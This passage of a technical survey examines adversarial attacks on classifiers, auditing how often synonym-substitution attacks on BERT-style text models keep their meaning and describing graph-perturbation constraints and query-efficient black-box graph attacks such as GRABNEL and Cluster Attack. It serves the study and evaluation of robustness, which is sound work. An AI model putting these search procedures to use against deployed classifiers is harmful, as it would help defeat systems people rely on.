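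Herel and colleagues instead had annotators judge complete texts, 100 for each attack and dataset, and multiplied the success rate by the share judged similar in meaning. This correction lowered TextFooler's success rate against RoBERTa from 96.4% to 41.5% on Rotten Tomatoes (also called MR) and from 90.5% to 7.2% on Yelp. The Yelp result implies that only about 8 of the 100 texts passed, so the corrected rate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 4% to 14%. Longer texts probably did worse because they contained more replacements, and one bad replacement can change the meaning.

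Herel and colleagues improved the results with a different encoder, built from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, including film and restaurant reviews, so that "good" and "bad" would receive different vectors. With this encoder, the corrected success rate was 61.4% on Rotten Tomatoes and 36.7% on Yelp. However, an encoder trained on sentiment may be less useful for topic or entailment tasks.

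In the largest audit, a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 378 adults judged short reviews altered by nine attacks on DistilBERT. They gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unchanged ones. The averages for individual attacks varied widely.

| Attack | Original label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
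| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

Readers guessing at random between two labels would score 50%, so BAE's reviews had lost most of their original sentiment. They were also the least suspicious in this table, probably because its masked language model picks words that fit the sentence.

Across all nine attacks, readers suspected alteration in 60.3% of altered reviews and 21.4% of unchanged ones. In the altered reviews they suspected, they identified 45.3% of the changed words. Unclear meaning made readers suspicious, but grammar mistakes didn't. Readers suspected 73.0% of the altered reviews in which they saw no errors and 44.6% of those in which they saw some, perhaps because people expect human writers to make mistakes.

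Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across shares of changed words up to 40%, so their sample doesn't represent what each attack normally produces. They found no correlation between the share of changed words and whether readers gave a text its original label. Limiting only the share of changed words may therefore do little to keep the label correct.

TextFooler appears in all four of these audits, with very different results.

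| Audit | Requirement | Share of TextFooler's texts that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | every replacement preserves the meaning | about 4% |
| Herel and colleagues, Yelp | the whole text has a similar meaning | about 8% |
| Herel and colleagues, Rotten Tomatoes | the whole text has a similar meaning | about 43% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | readers give the original label | 85.9% |

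The gap is probably due mainly to the difference in requirements, though the texts also differed. Changing "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" fails the first requirement and may fail the second, but the review is still negative. The last row is the most relevant for measuring robustness on sentiment, and TextFooler did much better there than its reputation suggests. The first three rows matter more for applications in which the text must keep its full meaning.

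### Correcting LBA's success rate

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label the texts that LBA produced against BERT at the smallest budget for each dataset. Multiplying the success rate by the share of texts that kept the original label gives an estimate of the valid success rate. For MR, this is 0.9066 × 0.662, or about 60%.

| Dataset | Queries | Success | GPT-4o accuracy, unchanged | Original label, altered | Corrected success |
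|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 91.5% | 66.2% | 60% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 68% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.7% | 92% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 93.3% | 91.9% | 80% |

MR has the second-highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. In short reviews, one or two words often determine the verdict, so replacements that flip BERT's label are more likely to flip the correct label too.

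The estimate assumes that GPT-4o's label is always correct and that the texts it labelled are representative of all the successes. It also counts every invalid text as a failure, although an attack that checked validity during the search might have used its remaining queries to find a valid one. The figures in the last column do not include a limit on similarity or changed words.

GPT-4o's accuracy on unchanged reviews allows a rough correction for its own mistakes. Suppose that it gives the correct label with probability a, whether or not a text has changed, and that an invalid text always has the opposite label. If m is the share of altered texts to which it gives the original label, the share v that really kept the label is

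v = (m − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

With m = 0.662 and a = 0.915, v is about 0.70, which raises the corrected success rate on MR from 60% to 63%. GPT-4o probably makes more mistakes on awkward altered texts than on ordinary ones, which would make the true rate higher than 63%. Some of these mistakes may occur because adversarial examples made for BERT also fool GPT-4o, even though people would understand them.

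A human evaluation supports the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered MR reviews from a separate test with 100 queries, and the volunteers gave the original label 70.4% of the time on average. Multiplying this by the attack's success rate of 93.6% gives a corrected rate of about 66%. The volunteers didn't label the unchanged reviews, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with the dataset anyway. With only 50 texts, the margin of error on the 70.4% is about 13 percentage points if the volunteers mostly agreed on each text.

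The average of 70.4% could mean that seven in ten reviews kept a label that everyone recognised while the other three reversed, in which case many of the adversarial examples would be valid. It could also mean that every review became ambiguous enough for three in ten readers to disagree, which would leave very few clearly valid examples. The published averages don't show which is closer to the truth.

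On MR with 50 queries, LBA changed about a third fewer words than TextHoaxer, another label-only attack (14.0% against 21.6%), but this apparently did little to preserve the correct label. GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of LBA's texts and 66.1% of TextHoaxer's. The volunteers' scores were 70.4% and 66.0%, a gap of about two texts in 50.

### Language models as judges

A model judge can label thousands of texts cheaply, but a tester first needs to know how well it agrees with people. Studies often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

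κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each answer "same meaning" 90% of the time, they are expected to agree on 82% of texts by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. This matters in audits where most texts are valid, because a judge that approves everything would still have high observed agreement.

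Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) report the closest validation to this task in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*. Their judge, a Gemini model, accepts an altered question only if it and the original entail each other. On 150 examples, the judge's kappa was 0.680 with one human annotator and 0.639 with the other. The kappas were higher, at 0.799 and 0.860, when the same model judged whether answers were faithful to a source text, so comparing meanings seems to be the harder task. Sharma and colleagues describe the agreement across the two tasks as substantial to strong.

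Agreement scores are higher when the comparison is easier. *CIPHER* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for a judge that decides whether an answer matches a reference answer. Differences between answers are often plain, such as a wrong quantity, while an adversarial text may differ from its original in one carefully chosen word. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge that graded how far five answers agreed in meaning had a weighted kappa of 0.79, but matched the experts' exact score only 66% of the time. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it is little help when the tester needs a yes or a no.

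Asking a model to judge the same pair of texts several times can show which pairs need a human reader. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) uses a judge that votes three times on whether two editing requests would have the same result. The judge agreed with a person on 95% of pairs when its votes were unanimous, but on only two of the four pairs when they were split. Four pairs are too few for a reliable rate, but having people check the split votes takes little effort. Unanimous votes also need spot checks, because a model can make the same mistake three times.

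A more formal check is the Alternative Annotator Test, which leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person did. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applies it to 50 items and three annotators per task. The model passed against two of the three annotators on one task and all three on the other, which meets the test's requirement of at least half. With an allowance of 0.15, the model could pass while agreeing slightly less well than a person.

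The main danger in checking synonym attacks is that the judge approves two texts because they look almost the same. Tran (2026) calls this "rubber-stamping near-identical text" in *perturber*, a tool that makes small changes to prompts. Tran measures edit distance (how much the characters changed) alongside the judge's verdict. High approval despite a large edit distance suggests that the judge isn't relying on surface similarity. But this test is inconclusive for attacks that change one word in twenty, because their edit distance is small by design.

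Tran also included changes meant to alter the content. The judge labeled 15% of these as having the same meaning, compared with 67% of the changes meant to be harmless. The test used only six original texts. In one example the judge approved, "What is the capital of France" became a question that begins "Why did the capital of France". The printed version stops there, but a question that begins this way is very unlikely to mean the same as the original.

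A tester can build a harder control from the audit sample by changing one word in each original review so that its verdict clearly reverses, for example by replacing "hardly" with "very" in "hardly memorable". The tester then mixes these pairs with the attack's outputs. If the judge approves 20 of 100 such pairs, its approval of the attack's texts is weak evidence that they kept their meaning. Asking the judge for the label of the altered text alone, as Guo and colleagues did, avoids the problem of near-identical pairs, but the judge can then be fooled in the same ways as any other classifier.

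The final audit should also use a different judge from any that the attack used as a filter, because the search will have favoured texts that the filter wrongly accepts.

### When a flawed example still reveals a fault

Chiang and Lee conclude that most of these texts are not reasonable inputs and so unsuitable for measuring a classifier's weaknesses. One reply is that a text still reveals a fault in the classifier if it misleads people only slightly but the classifier completely. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, altering the reviews lowered readers' agreement with the original label by 17 percentage points, while DistilBERT misclassified all the altered reviews.

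That comparison is biased against the classifier because the attacks selected the reviews on which it failed. A better test would give the same texts to readers and to a second classifier that was not used in the search. If the second classifier's accuracy falls about as much as the readers' does, the texts may simply be harder. If its accuracy falls much more, the two classifiers probably share a weakness that people don't have.

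A single changed text can still count as an adversarial example if its wording is clumsy, provided readers still agree on the original label, because real users write clumsy text too. Tran lists cases in which a doubled space, a typo or a confusion such as "their" for "there" changed a language model's answer to a science question from correct to wrong. The confusions changed about fifty answers on each model but hardly affected overall accuracy, because the new errors and new correct answers roughly balanced.

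If readers split evenly, the text has no clear correct label, and a flip alone is not an error. The classifier's confidence can still be a fault, as when BERT labelled the "just memorable" review positive with almost complete confidence. If readers agree on the new label, the reply fails, because the classifier has labelled the changed text correctly.

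## Deciding which changes to a graph are small enough

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In graph classification, each whole graph gets one label. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, give the example of a molecule whose atoms are nodes and whose bonds are edges. The label indicates whether the molecule stops HIV from replicating. In node classification, the data form one large graph, and each node has its own label. In Cora, for example, the nodes are 2,708 research papers and the edges are 5,278 citation links between them. Each paper belongs to one of seven topics, and its features indicate which of 1,433 words it contains.

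A graph neural network computes each node's representation from its neighbours, so changing a link can change a paper's predicted topic even if the paper's words stay the same.

Readers can judge whether an edited review is still negative, but not whether an edited graph still has the same label. A chemist would need a laboratory test to find out whether a molecule still blocks HIV after a bond has moved. In the Cora citation network, nobody would notice two altered links among 5,278. Someone who read a paper in the network could name its topic, but not say whether its altered links still indicate that topic. Researchers therefore rely on rules that a program can check, though none of them measures meaning directly.

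### Caps on edge flips

The most common rule limits the number of edge flips:

Σ |A_uv − A′_uv| ≤ Δ

The sum runs over all pairs of nodes. A_uv is 1 if the original graph has an edge between u and v and 0 if it doesn't, and A′ describes the altered graph in the same way. Some studies also count changed features towards Δ.

One way to keep changes small is to limit the attacker to a fixed number of them. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) allowed a single change. Six attacks each caused a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard graph neural network, to misclassify 26% to 32% of the papers they targeted in the Cora citation graph.

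The number of edge flips can be capped at a share of all edges in the graph. In the citation graph Cora, a 5% cap allows 263 flips, and an attack can use them all on a few papers. On small graphs, this kind of cap can be too strict to use. For a molecule with 25 bonds, 1% is a quarter of a flip. *PEANUT* (2026), an attack that adds nodes, gives each new node at least one edge even when the cap allows less than one, so the actual change can exceed the cap.

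The number of changes allowed, Δ, can depend on the target node's degree, which is the number of edges it has. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) sets Δ to the degree plus two, because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. This lets the attack remove all of a node's edges and add two new ones.

Other rules restrict where changes may occur. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) combines caps with a list of "fragile" edges, the only ones that may change. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) lets an attack alter at most r nodes, none with a degree above m. These limits describe what an outsider could reach, but they don't establish whether the correct label stays the same after the changes.

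### Two flips at two different nodes

Suppose there are only two topics, A and B, and papers on the same topic are 4.2 times as likely to be linked as papers on different topics. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) uses this ratio to imitate Cora. Each link to an A paper then multiplies the odds that a paper is about A by roughly 4.2, and each link to a B paper divides them by the same factor. Missing links barely change these odds, because most pairs of papers have no link.

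Now remove one link to an A paper and add one to a B paper.

| Paper | Links before | Odds of topic A before | Links after | Odds of topic A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| well connected | 16 to A, 4 to B | 30 million to 1 | 15 to A, 5 to B | 1.7 million to 1 |
| two neighbours | 2 to A | 18 to 1 | 1 to A, 1 to B | 1 to 1 |

The two flips make no practical difference to the first paper, but they cancel all the evidence from the second paper's links, so the classifier has only that paper's words to use. A fixed cap of two flips counts both changes as equally small.

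Setting the cap to the degree plus two makes this worse. If every flip counts against topic A, the links of any paper on topic A end up favouring topic B by at least 18 to 1, however many neighbours the paper had.

### Nettack's two tests

Zügner and colleagues' attack, Nettack, adds two tests to its cap. The first compares degree distributions, which show how many nodes have each degree. In many real networks, these roughly follow a power law, with the share of nodes of degree d proportional to d^−α. The test fits a power law to the original degrees, the altered degrees and both sets combined, and calculates

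Λ = 2[l(original) + l(altered) − l(combined)]

where l is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the power law fits. Nettack accepts a change only if Λ is below about 0.004. This is strict, since 95% of pairs of samples from the same power law would give a larger value. (The printed formula for l adds the sum of the log degrees, which a power law should subtract, so anyone reusing the test should check the sign.)

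The test can't detect changes that keep every degree the same, however strict the threshold. For example, an attacker can remove one link from the paper with two neighbours on topic A, and also remove a link between two B papers elsewhere in the graph. The attacker then links the paper to one of those B papers and its former neighbour to the other. Every degree stays the same and Λ is exactly zero, but the paper now has one link to A and one to B, as in the table.

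Gosch and colleagues point out that repeated swaps can rewire a graph until most links join nodes of different classes. If the swapped nodes have matching degrees, the swaps also preserve degree assortativity, which measures whether nodes tend to link to others of similar degree.

Nettack's second test covers features, which in its citation data are the words in each paper's abstract. It allows the attack to add word i to a paper only if

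(1/|S|) Σ E_ij/d_j > σ

where the sum runs over the set S of words already in the paper. E_ij is 1 if words i and j appear together in at least one paper, and d_j is the number of different words that appear with j. The threshold σ is half the highest value the left side could reach.

Suppose a paper contains "bayesian", "inference" and "approach", which appear with 50, 100 and 1,000 other words (invented figures). Before the division by |S|, a new word that appears with all three would score 0.031, and a word needs more than half of that, 0.0155, to pass. A word seen with both "inference" and "approach" scores 0.011 and fails, but a word seen only with "bayesian" scores 0.020 and passes, so appearing once with a rare word can be enough.

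Without the tests, the words that Nettack most often changed in papers on neural networks included "david". With them, the top words were "probabilistic", "probability", "bayesian" and "inference". These look more natural, but probabilistic models are another topic in the dataset, so adding such words may bring the paper closer to a different correct label. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) describes the test as maintaining "semantic coherence", which overstates what it does, since it checks only whether words have appeared together.

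The tests also did little to weaken the attack. When every change had to pass both tests and the number of changes was capped at the targeted paper's degree plus two, a GCN retrained on the altered graph labelled 1% of the targeted papers correctly, down from 90% before the attack.

### Limits for injected nodes

Node injection doesn't change the existing nodes or edges, so it needs its own limits. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) caps the number of new nodes and the degree of each, and keeps all their features between the lowest and highest values in the original data.

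New nodes can still stand out because they are unlike their neighbours. Homophily is the tendency of similar nodes to link to each other. Chen and colleagues measure it for node u as

h_u = cos(X_u, r_u), where r_u = Σ X_j / √(d_j d_u)

X_u is the feature vector of node u, d_u is its degree, and the sum runs over its neighbours j. A value of h near 1 means that the node resembles its neighbours. The constraint limits how far the distribution of h over the whole graph may shift.

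Ordinary injection attacks fail this test badly because they use features that do as much damage as possible, which produces many nodes with unusually low homophily. Rejecting every edge that breaks the limit would remove all the injected edges, so Chen and colleagues reward homophily during the search. They check the result with defences that delete links between dissimilar nodes.

The constraint works less well for edge flips, which hardly change the distribution. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) derives a bound in which the change in a graph's overall homophily grows with the share of edges altered, and presents this as a reason why its attack is hard to notice. The bound also means that homophily measured over the whole graph is a poor guide to changes around one node, since two flips in Cora affect only 0.04% of the edges.

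Injecting nodes can also count as a small change if the new nodes have realistic features. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) connected graphs of social-network users to real users from other graphs. Even with a budget of 25%, no altered graph had lower homophily than the training graphs.

*Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives each target node only one new edge and allows no edges between injected nodes. It also tries to keep the classifier's labels for nearby nodes unchanged, which limits side effects, but checking the labels takes queries.

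### Rules of the domain

Domain knowledge can rule out changes that a general similarity measure would accept. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that a real adversary may not be able to change arbitrary edges. In a citation network, for example, new papers can cite an old one, but nobody can remove a reference from a paper already in print.

For molecules, the basic rule is valence, the number of bonds an atom can form. A carbon atom forms four, so an edge flip that adds a fifth produces an impossible molecule. Wan and colleagues' attack can flip edges, move them or inject nodes, and none of these operations guarantees a valid molecule by itself.

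An edited molecule must be valid, but validity does not guarantee that it keeps a label that depends on chemical behaviour. Ethanol has two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in the order C–C–O. Moving one bond gives C–O–C, which is dimethyl ether. Both have the formula C₂H₆O and satisfy every valence rule, but ethanol is a liquid at room temperature and dimethyl ether is a gas.

### The constraints compared

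| Constraint | Forbids | Lets through | Queries to check | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed cap | more than Δ flips | cutting off a node with few neighbours | none | the changes |
| share of all edges | flips above the share | spending every flip on one node | none | number of edges |
| degree plus two | more flips than that at one node | replacing all its neighbours | none | the node's degree |
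| limits on altered nodes | altering too many nodes, or popular ones | harmful changes at permitted nodes | none | degrees of altered nodes |
| degree distribution | a shift in the degree counts | swaps that keep every degree | none | all degrees |
| feature co-occurrence | words unfamiliar beside the existing ones | typical words of another topic | none | all features |
| homophily | many nodes unlike their neighbours | similar nodes from another class | none | whole graph |
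| stable labels nearby | side effects on neighbours | a new correct label for the target | yes | nearby nodes |
| chemical validity | impossible molecules | a different, valid molecule | none | the molecule |

### Graphs with computable labels

To find out how often changes within a cap alter the correct label, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, whose probabilities are known exactly. It adds nodes one at a time:

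1. A coin flip decides the node's class.
2. The node gets 21 random features, whose average values depend on its class. The two classes' averages are K standard deviations apart.
3. The node links to each existing node with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

In a graph of 1,000 nodes, each node has on average about 3.2 links to nodes of its own class and 0.7 to nodes of the other, as in Cora. Because the probabilities are known, a program can calculate which class is more likely for any node, before and after a change to the graph. Choosing the more likely class gives the best possible classifier, g, which Gosch and colleagues use to define the correct label.

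They then linked each test node to Δ nodes of the other class and recorded how often g changed its answer.

| | K = 1 | K = 1.5 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of g from features alone | 68.4% | 76.5% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Label changed, 1 edge | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Label changed, 2 edges | 25.7% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Label changed, 4 edges | 66.6% | 58.1% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
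| Label changed, degree plus two | 99.4% | 92.9% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The pattern follows from the model's formulas. One edge shifts the natural logarithm of the odds by 1.44, while the features contribute K²/2 on average. The features therefore contribute about a third as much as one edge at K = 1 and nearly nine times as much at K = 5.

These percentages are the share of nodes whose correct label changes in at least one graph within the cap. They don't measure how many of an attack's successes are invalid, because an attack may fool the classifier before the correct label changes.

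### Measuring over-robustness

Comparing the tested classifier f with the standard g reveals two kinds of fault. Suppose f and g agree on the original graph. If a change to the graph changes f's answer but not g's, the altered graph is an adversarial example. If it changes g's answer but not f's, Gosch and colleagues call f over-robust.

To measure this, they count how many edge changes f withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree, and average the results to get R(f). R(f, g) is the same average, but counts only changes that leave g's answer the same. The over-robust share is

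R_over = 1 − R(f, g)/R(f)

If a classifier f keeps its prediction through five changes at a node with four neighbours, but only the first three preserve the correct label, then 1 − (3/4)/(5/4) = 40% of the changes it withstands do not preserve that label.

The share depends heavily on the attack. The table shows results for a GCN when each attack could make as many changes as the node had neighbours.

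| Attack | K = 0.5 | K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| link to the most similar nodes of the other class | 30.3% | 19.8% |
| link to random nodes of the other class | 29.2% | 16.8% |
| Nettack | 11.4% | 2.4% |
| GR-BCD, which uses the classifier's gradients | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Strong attacks usually fool the GCN before the correct label changes, so they reveal less over-robustness. On similar graphs with power-law degrees, Nettack's degree test barely changed the share of over-robustness.

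Weak attacks can even reverse a ranking of classifiers by robustness. With random links, label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges, ranked last on the ordinary measure. After correction for changed labels, it ranked first for K up to 0.5. Tests with small query budgets are more prone to this problem because an attack with few queries is more likely to be weak.

### How far this carries to real graphs

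A "correct" answer could mean the class a node was given or the class its edges make more likely. In the model, each node gets its class before its edges, so adding edges changes which class is more likely but not the class it was given. Moving a bond creates a different molecule, but adding a false citation doesn't change a paper's topic. A classifier that keeps its answer after the false citation is therefore right. If it changes its answer, it is wrong about the topic, but the best possible classifier that treated the links as genuine would make the same mistake.

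No one can calculate g for a real citation network, so Gosch and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of over-robustness on Cora-ML, a related dataset. They linked each paper to similar papers on another topic until a GCN changed its prediction. Most predictions stayed the same even after the paper had gained several times its original number of links. For papers that started with one link, the median was more than ten new links, whereas in the two-topic calculation a single link to the other topic would cancel the evidence from the original link. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most stable predictions are over-robust. Consistent with this, adding label propagation to the GCN made its predictions much less stable but hardly changed its accuracy (86.7% against 87.1%).

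The evidence is suggestive at best, because the attack was weak and a paper's words may justify an unchanged prediction. The main unknown, equivalent to K, is how much the words reveal about the correct label. On Cora, label propagation reached 85.4% accuracy without using any words, compared with 87.6% for a GCN, so the links clearly carry a lot of information. A tester can estimate how informative the words are by training a classifier on them alone, which takes no queries. If that classifier does nearly as well as the full model, a few edge flips are less likely to change the correct label.

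If the neighbours' labels are known and linked nodes usually share a label, a tester can also reject any change after which the node no longer shares a label with most of its neighbours. Under this rule, the tester would accept the two flips at the well-connected paper but reject them at the paper with two neighbours.

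## Searching for graph changes with few queries

A graph with 30 nodes has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs of nodes, and so 435 possible edge flips. There are 94,395 ways to choose two flips and about 13.6 million ways to choose three. A tester with 500 queries could try all 435 single flips, but only about one in 190 of the two-flip combinations. On large graphs, even single flips are too many to try. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, and an attack that changes only one paper's links has 2,707 flips to choose from.

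### GRABNEL: one flip at a time

GRABNEL, an attack by Wan and colleagues, uses a classifier's scores to change the label it predicts for a whole graph. The attack searches for changes to the graph that increase a loss, defined as the log of the highest wrong label's score minus the log of the correct label's score. The predicted label becomes wrong when the loss rises above zero.

GRABNEL decides which graphs to query by predicting the loss from counts of local patterns. It finds these patterns with the Weisfeiler–Lehman procedure, a standard way to compare graphs, which gives each node a new label made from its own label and its neighbours' labels. In ethanol (C–C–O), one round produces the labels "carbon next to a carbon", "carbon next to a carbon and an oxygen", and "oxygen next to a carbon". In dimethyl ether (C–O–C), it labels both carbons "carbon next to an oxygen" and the oxygen "oxygen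 next to two carbons". The two molecules share none of these new labels, although they contain the same atoms.

A linear model then estimates the loss of an altered graph G′ as

loss(G′) ≈ Σ αⱼ φⱼ(G′)

where φⱼ is the number of times pattern j occurs and αⱼ is its weight, estimated from the replies. There may be more patterns than replies, so the model keeps a weight near zero unless the replies support a larger one. It also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and GRABNEL uses expected improvement, the rule from the Bayesian text attack of Lee and colleagues, to choose what to query.

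The search proceeds in stages:

1. It divides the query budget equally among the allowed flips. Wan and colleagues allow 40 queries per flip.
2. It queries a few random graphs that differ from the original by one flip, and fits the model to the replies.
3. A genetic search looks for promising flips using only the model's predictions. The attack queries the best five, refits the model and repeats.
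4. If the stage's queries run out before the label changes, the attack keeps the flip that raised the loss most and starts the next stage from there.

With a limit of two flips on the 30-node graph, this takes at most 80 queries. The attack avoids searching the 94,395 possible pairs of flips directly, but it can miss two flips that work only together. A later stage can undo an earlier flip.

The table shows results against a GCN on graphs of actors who appeared together (IMDB-M), protein structures (PROTEINS) and research collaborations (COLLAB). The limits are for a graph of average size, and the success rates are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack. "Random in stages" keeps GRABNEL's stages but chooses flips at random instead of using the model.

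| Dataset | Flips allowed | Queries allowed | Random | Genetic | Random in stages | GRABNEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M | 5 | 200 | 6% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| PROTEINS | 45 | 1,800 | 73% | 79% | 86% | 85% |
| COLLAB | 166 | 6,640 | 16% | 26% | 38% | 56% |

The stages account for much of the gain over random search. On PROTEINS the model adds nothing, probably because the limit on edge flips is so loose. An average protein graph has 73 edges, so 45 flips can change most of it, and many of the graphs counted as successes may now have a different correct label.

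The model is more useful under strict limits. When Wan and colleagues cut the PROTEINS limit to about four flips and 160 queries, GRABNEL succeeded on 63% of graphs, compared with 55% for random flips made in stages. With about one flip and 40 queries, the rates were 27% and 16%.

A tester can also reduce the number of candidates without using queries. On PROTEINS, allowing new edges only between nodes within two steps of each other did not lower GRABNEL's success rate. The flips it found tended to lie close together even without this limit.

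### The bandit attack

Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, attack single nodes in citation graphs. They use score feedback, 50 queries and at most five changed links, all at the target node. Their attack keeps a vector v with one number for every other node, which represents how promising it is to flip the link to that node. Each round has four steps:

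1. Draw a random direction u of length 1 and add a small multiple of it, δu, to v.
2. Flip the links to the five nodes with the highest values, and query the classifier.
3. Calculate the loss L, which here is the correct label's score minus the highest wrong label's score.
4. Replace v with v − η(N/δ)Lu, where N is the number of nodes and η sets the step size, and then bring v back within the limits.

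Step 4 estimates a gradient from a single reply. Suppose the loss is 0.5 in direction (0.8, 0.6) and 0.3 in the opposite direction. Multiplying each loss by its direction and adding the results gives (0.16, 0.12), which points towards the higher loss. One reply isn't enough to find that direction, because a loss of 0.5 could be higher or lower than the loss in other directions. The single-reply estimate is therefore right only on average, and 50 queries allow little averaging.

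The published settings make the problem worse. On Cora, N = 2,708, η = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 10⁻⁶, so the update multiplies Lu by about 270,000. A typical entry of u is about 0.02, so even a loss of 0.01 changes a typical entry of v by about 50, while the limits keep every entry between 0 and 0.3. Each update therefore erases the previous values of v, and δu is far too small to affect the choice of links. As printed, the attack tries an almost completely new random set of links in each round. It also returns the last set it tried, even if an earlier one flipped the label. The code may differ from the paper on both points.

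The attack succeeded on more than 80% of target nodes in the citation graphs, while the next best attack, which used reinforcement learning, reached at most 80%. For images converted to graphs, with a limit of 15 flips, the rates were about 60% and less than 53%. The attack also beat a baseline that changed links between random pairs of nodes. If most of those pairs did not include the target, the baseline was much weaker than random flips at the target would have been.

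Another baseline, ZOO, estimates the effect of each link separately. On Cora, one step takes 5,416 queries, so a comparison at 50 queries is a poor test of ZOO.

The limits on changes are also looser than they seem. Changing a link uses between 1 and 5 units of a total budget of 25, so five changes can never exceed it. An average paper in Cora has about four links, so five changes can replace all of its neighbours.

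### How many queries reinforcement learning needs

The reinforcement-learning attack in these comparisons is RL-S2V, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a policy, a rule for choosing the next edge to flip, by rewarding choices that mislead the classifier. Wang and colleagues reported that RL-S2V needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries as the bandit attack to reach the same success rate.

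Wan and colleagues counted the queries used to train the policy and found a much larger gap in query use between RL-S2V and GRABNEL, of several orders of magnitude. The other comparison probably left out the training queries, since it describes RL-S2V as using one query per round during the attack and mentions its training separately. Training could be worthwhile for a tester with many similar graphs, because a trained policy needs few queries on each new one. For a few dozen graphs, training would account for most of the queries.

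The test by Wan and colleagues used artificial graphs with 15 to 20 nodes, labeled by their number of separate components. Each attack could flip one edge. Before querying the classifier, the program rejected any flip that changed the number of components, so every successful attack made the classifier give a wrong label.

However, the graphs were too small to test the search properly. They had only 105 to 190 possible flips, while GRABNEL could use 100 queries and random search 400. Trying every flip would take at most 190 queries and would find any adversarial example. Random search did very well here. Dai and colleagues had reported it as a weak baseline, but they had given it only one query per graph.

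### Searching for the boundary with labels only

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, attack graph classifiers that return only a label. Because these classifiers return no scores, the search instead uses the distance to the decision boundary, where the label changes.

A direction gives each pair of nodes a weight. Moving further in that direction increases all the weights in proportion, and a pair's edge flips when its weight passes a cutoff. If the label changes only once between 0 and 64 flips, a binary search finds the number of flips at which it changes with about six queries.

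The attack then looks for a direction in which the boundary is closer. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, who summarise the method in *Cluster Attack*, the estimated gradient is

(1/Q) Σ sgn[ (p(ΔA + μu) − p(ΔA))/μ · u ]

where ΔA is the current direction, p is the distance to the boundary, u is a random change of direction, μ is the size of that change, and Q is the number of samples. The formula needs only the sign of the difference in distance. The tester can get this with one query, by moving the old distance in the new direction. If the classifier returns a wrong label there, the boundary is no further away than before, and otherwise it probably is.

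If Q = 20 and remeasuring the distance takes six queries, each step takes 26 queries, so a budget of 100 allows three steps and a budget of 1,000 allows 38. Many small changes of direction also leave the same edges flipped, so querying the resulting graph provides no new information. Each sample therefore has to change the direction enough to alter the graph.

When the query budget is small, the number of changes left in the final graph matters as much as the success rate. The same is true of label-only text attacks that start from a heavily changed text.

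### Turning node injection into clustering

Cluster Attack adds new nodes to a citation graph and chooses the new nodes' features using the target nodes' scores. In the main tests, it adds four nodes and connects each target to one of them. With ten targets, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to do this. Each way groups together the targets that share a new node, so choosing the edges amounts to clustering the targets.

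1. For each target, the attack connects one trial node with random features. It switches the features on or off one at a time and keeps each switch that makes the target more likely to get the wrong label.
2. It groups targets whose trial nodes ended up with similar features, using k-means, a standard clustering method.
3. It connects one new node to each group, starts from the group's average features, and improves them with more queries.

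On Cora, the attack tests all 1,433 word features for every target and every new node. The table compares it with a version of Nettack that adds nodes one after another. An attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the target a particular wrong label chosen in advance.

| Target nodes | Queries, all targets | Cluster Attack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,031 | 99% | 68% |
| 5 | 12,897 | 93% | 73% |
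| 7 | 15,763 | 84% | 72% |
| 10 | 20,062 | 72% | 70% |

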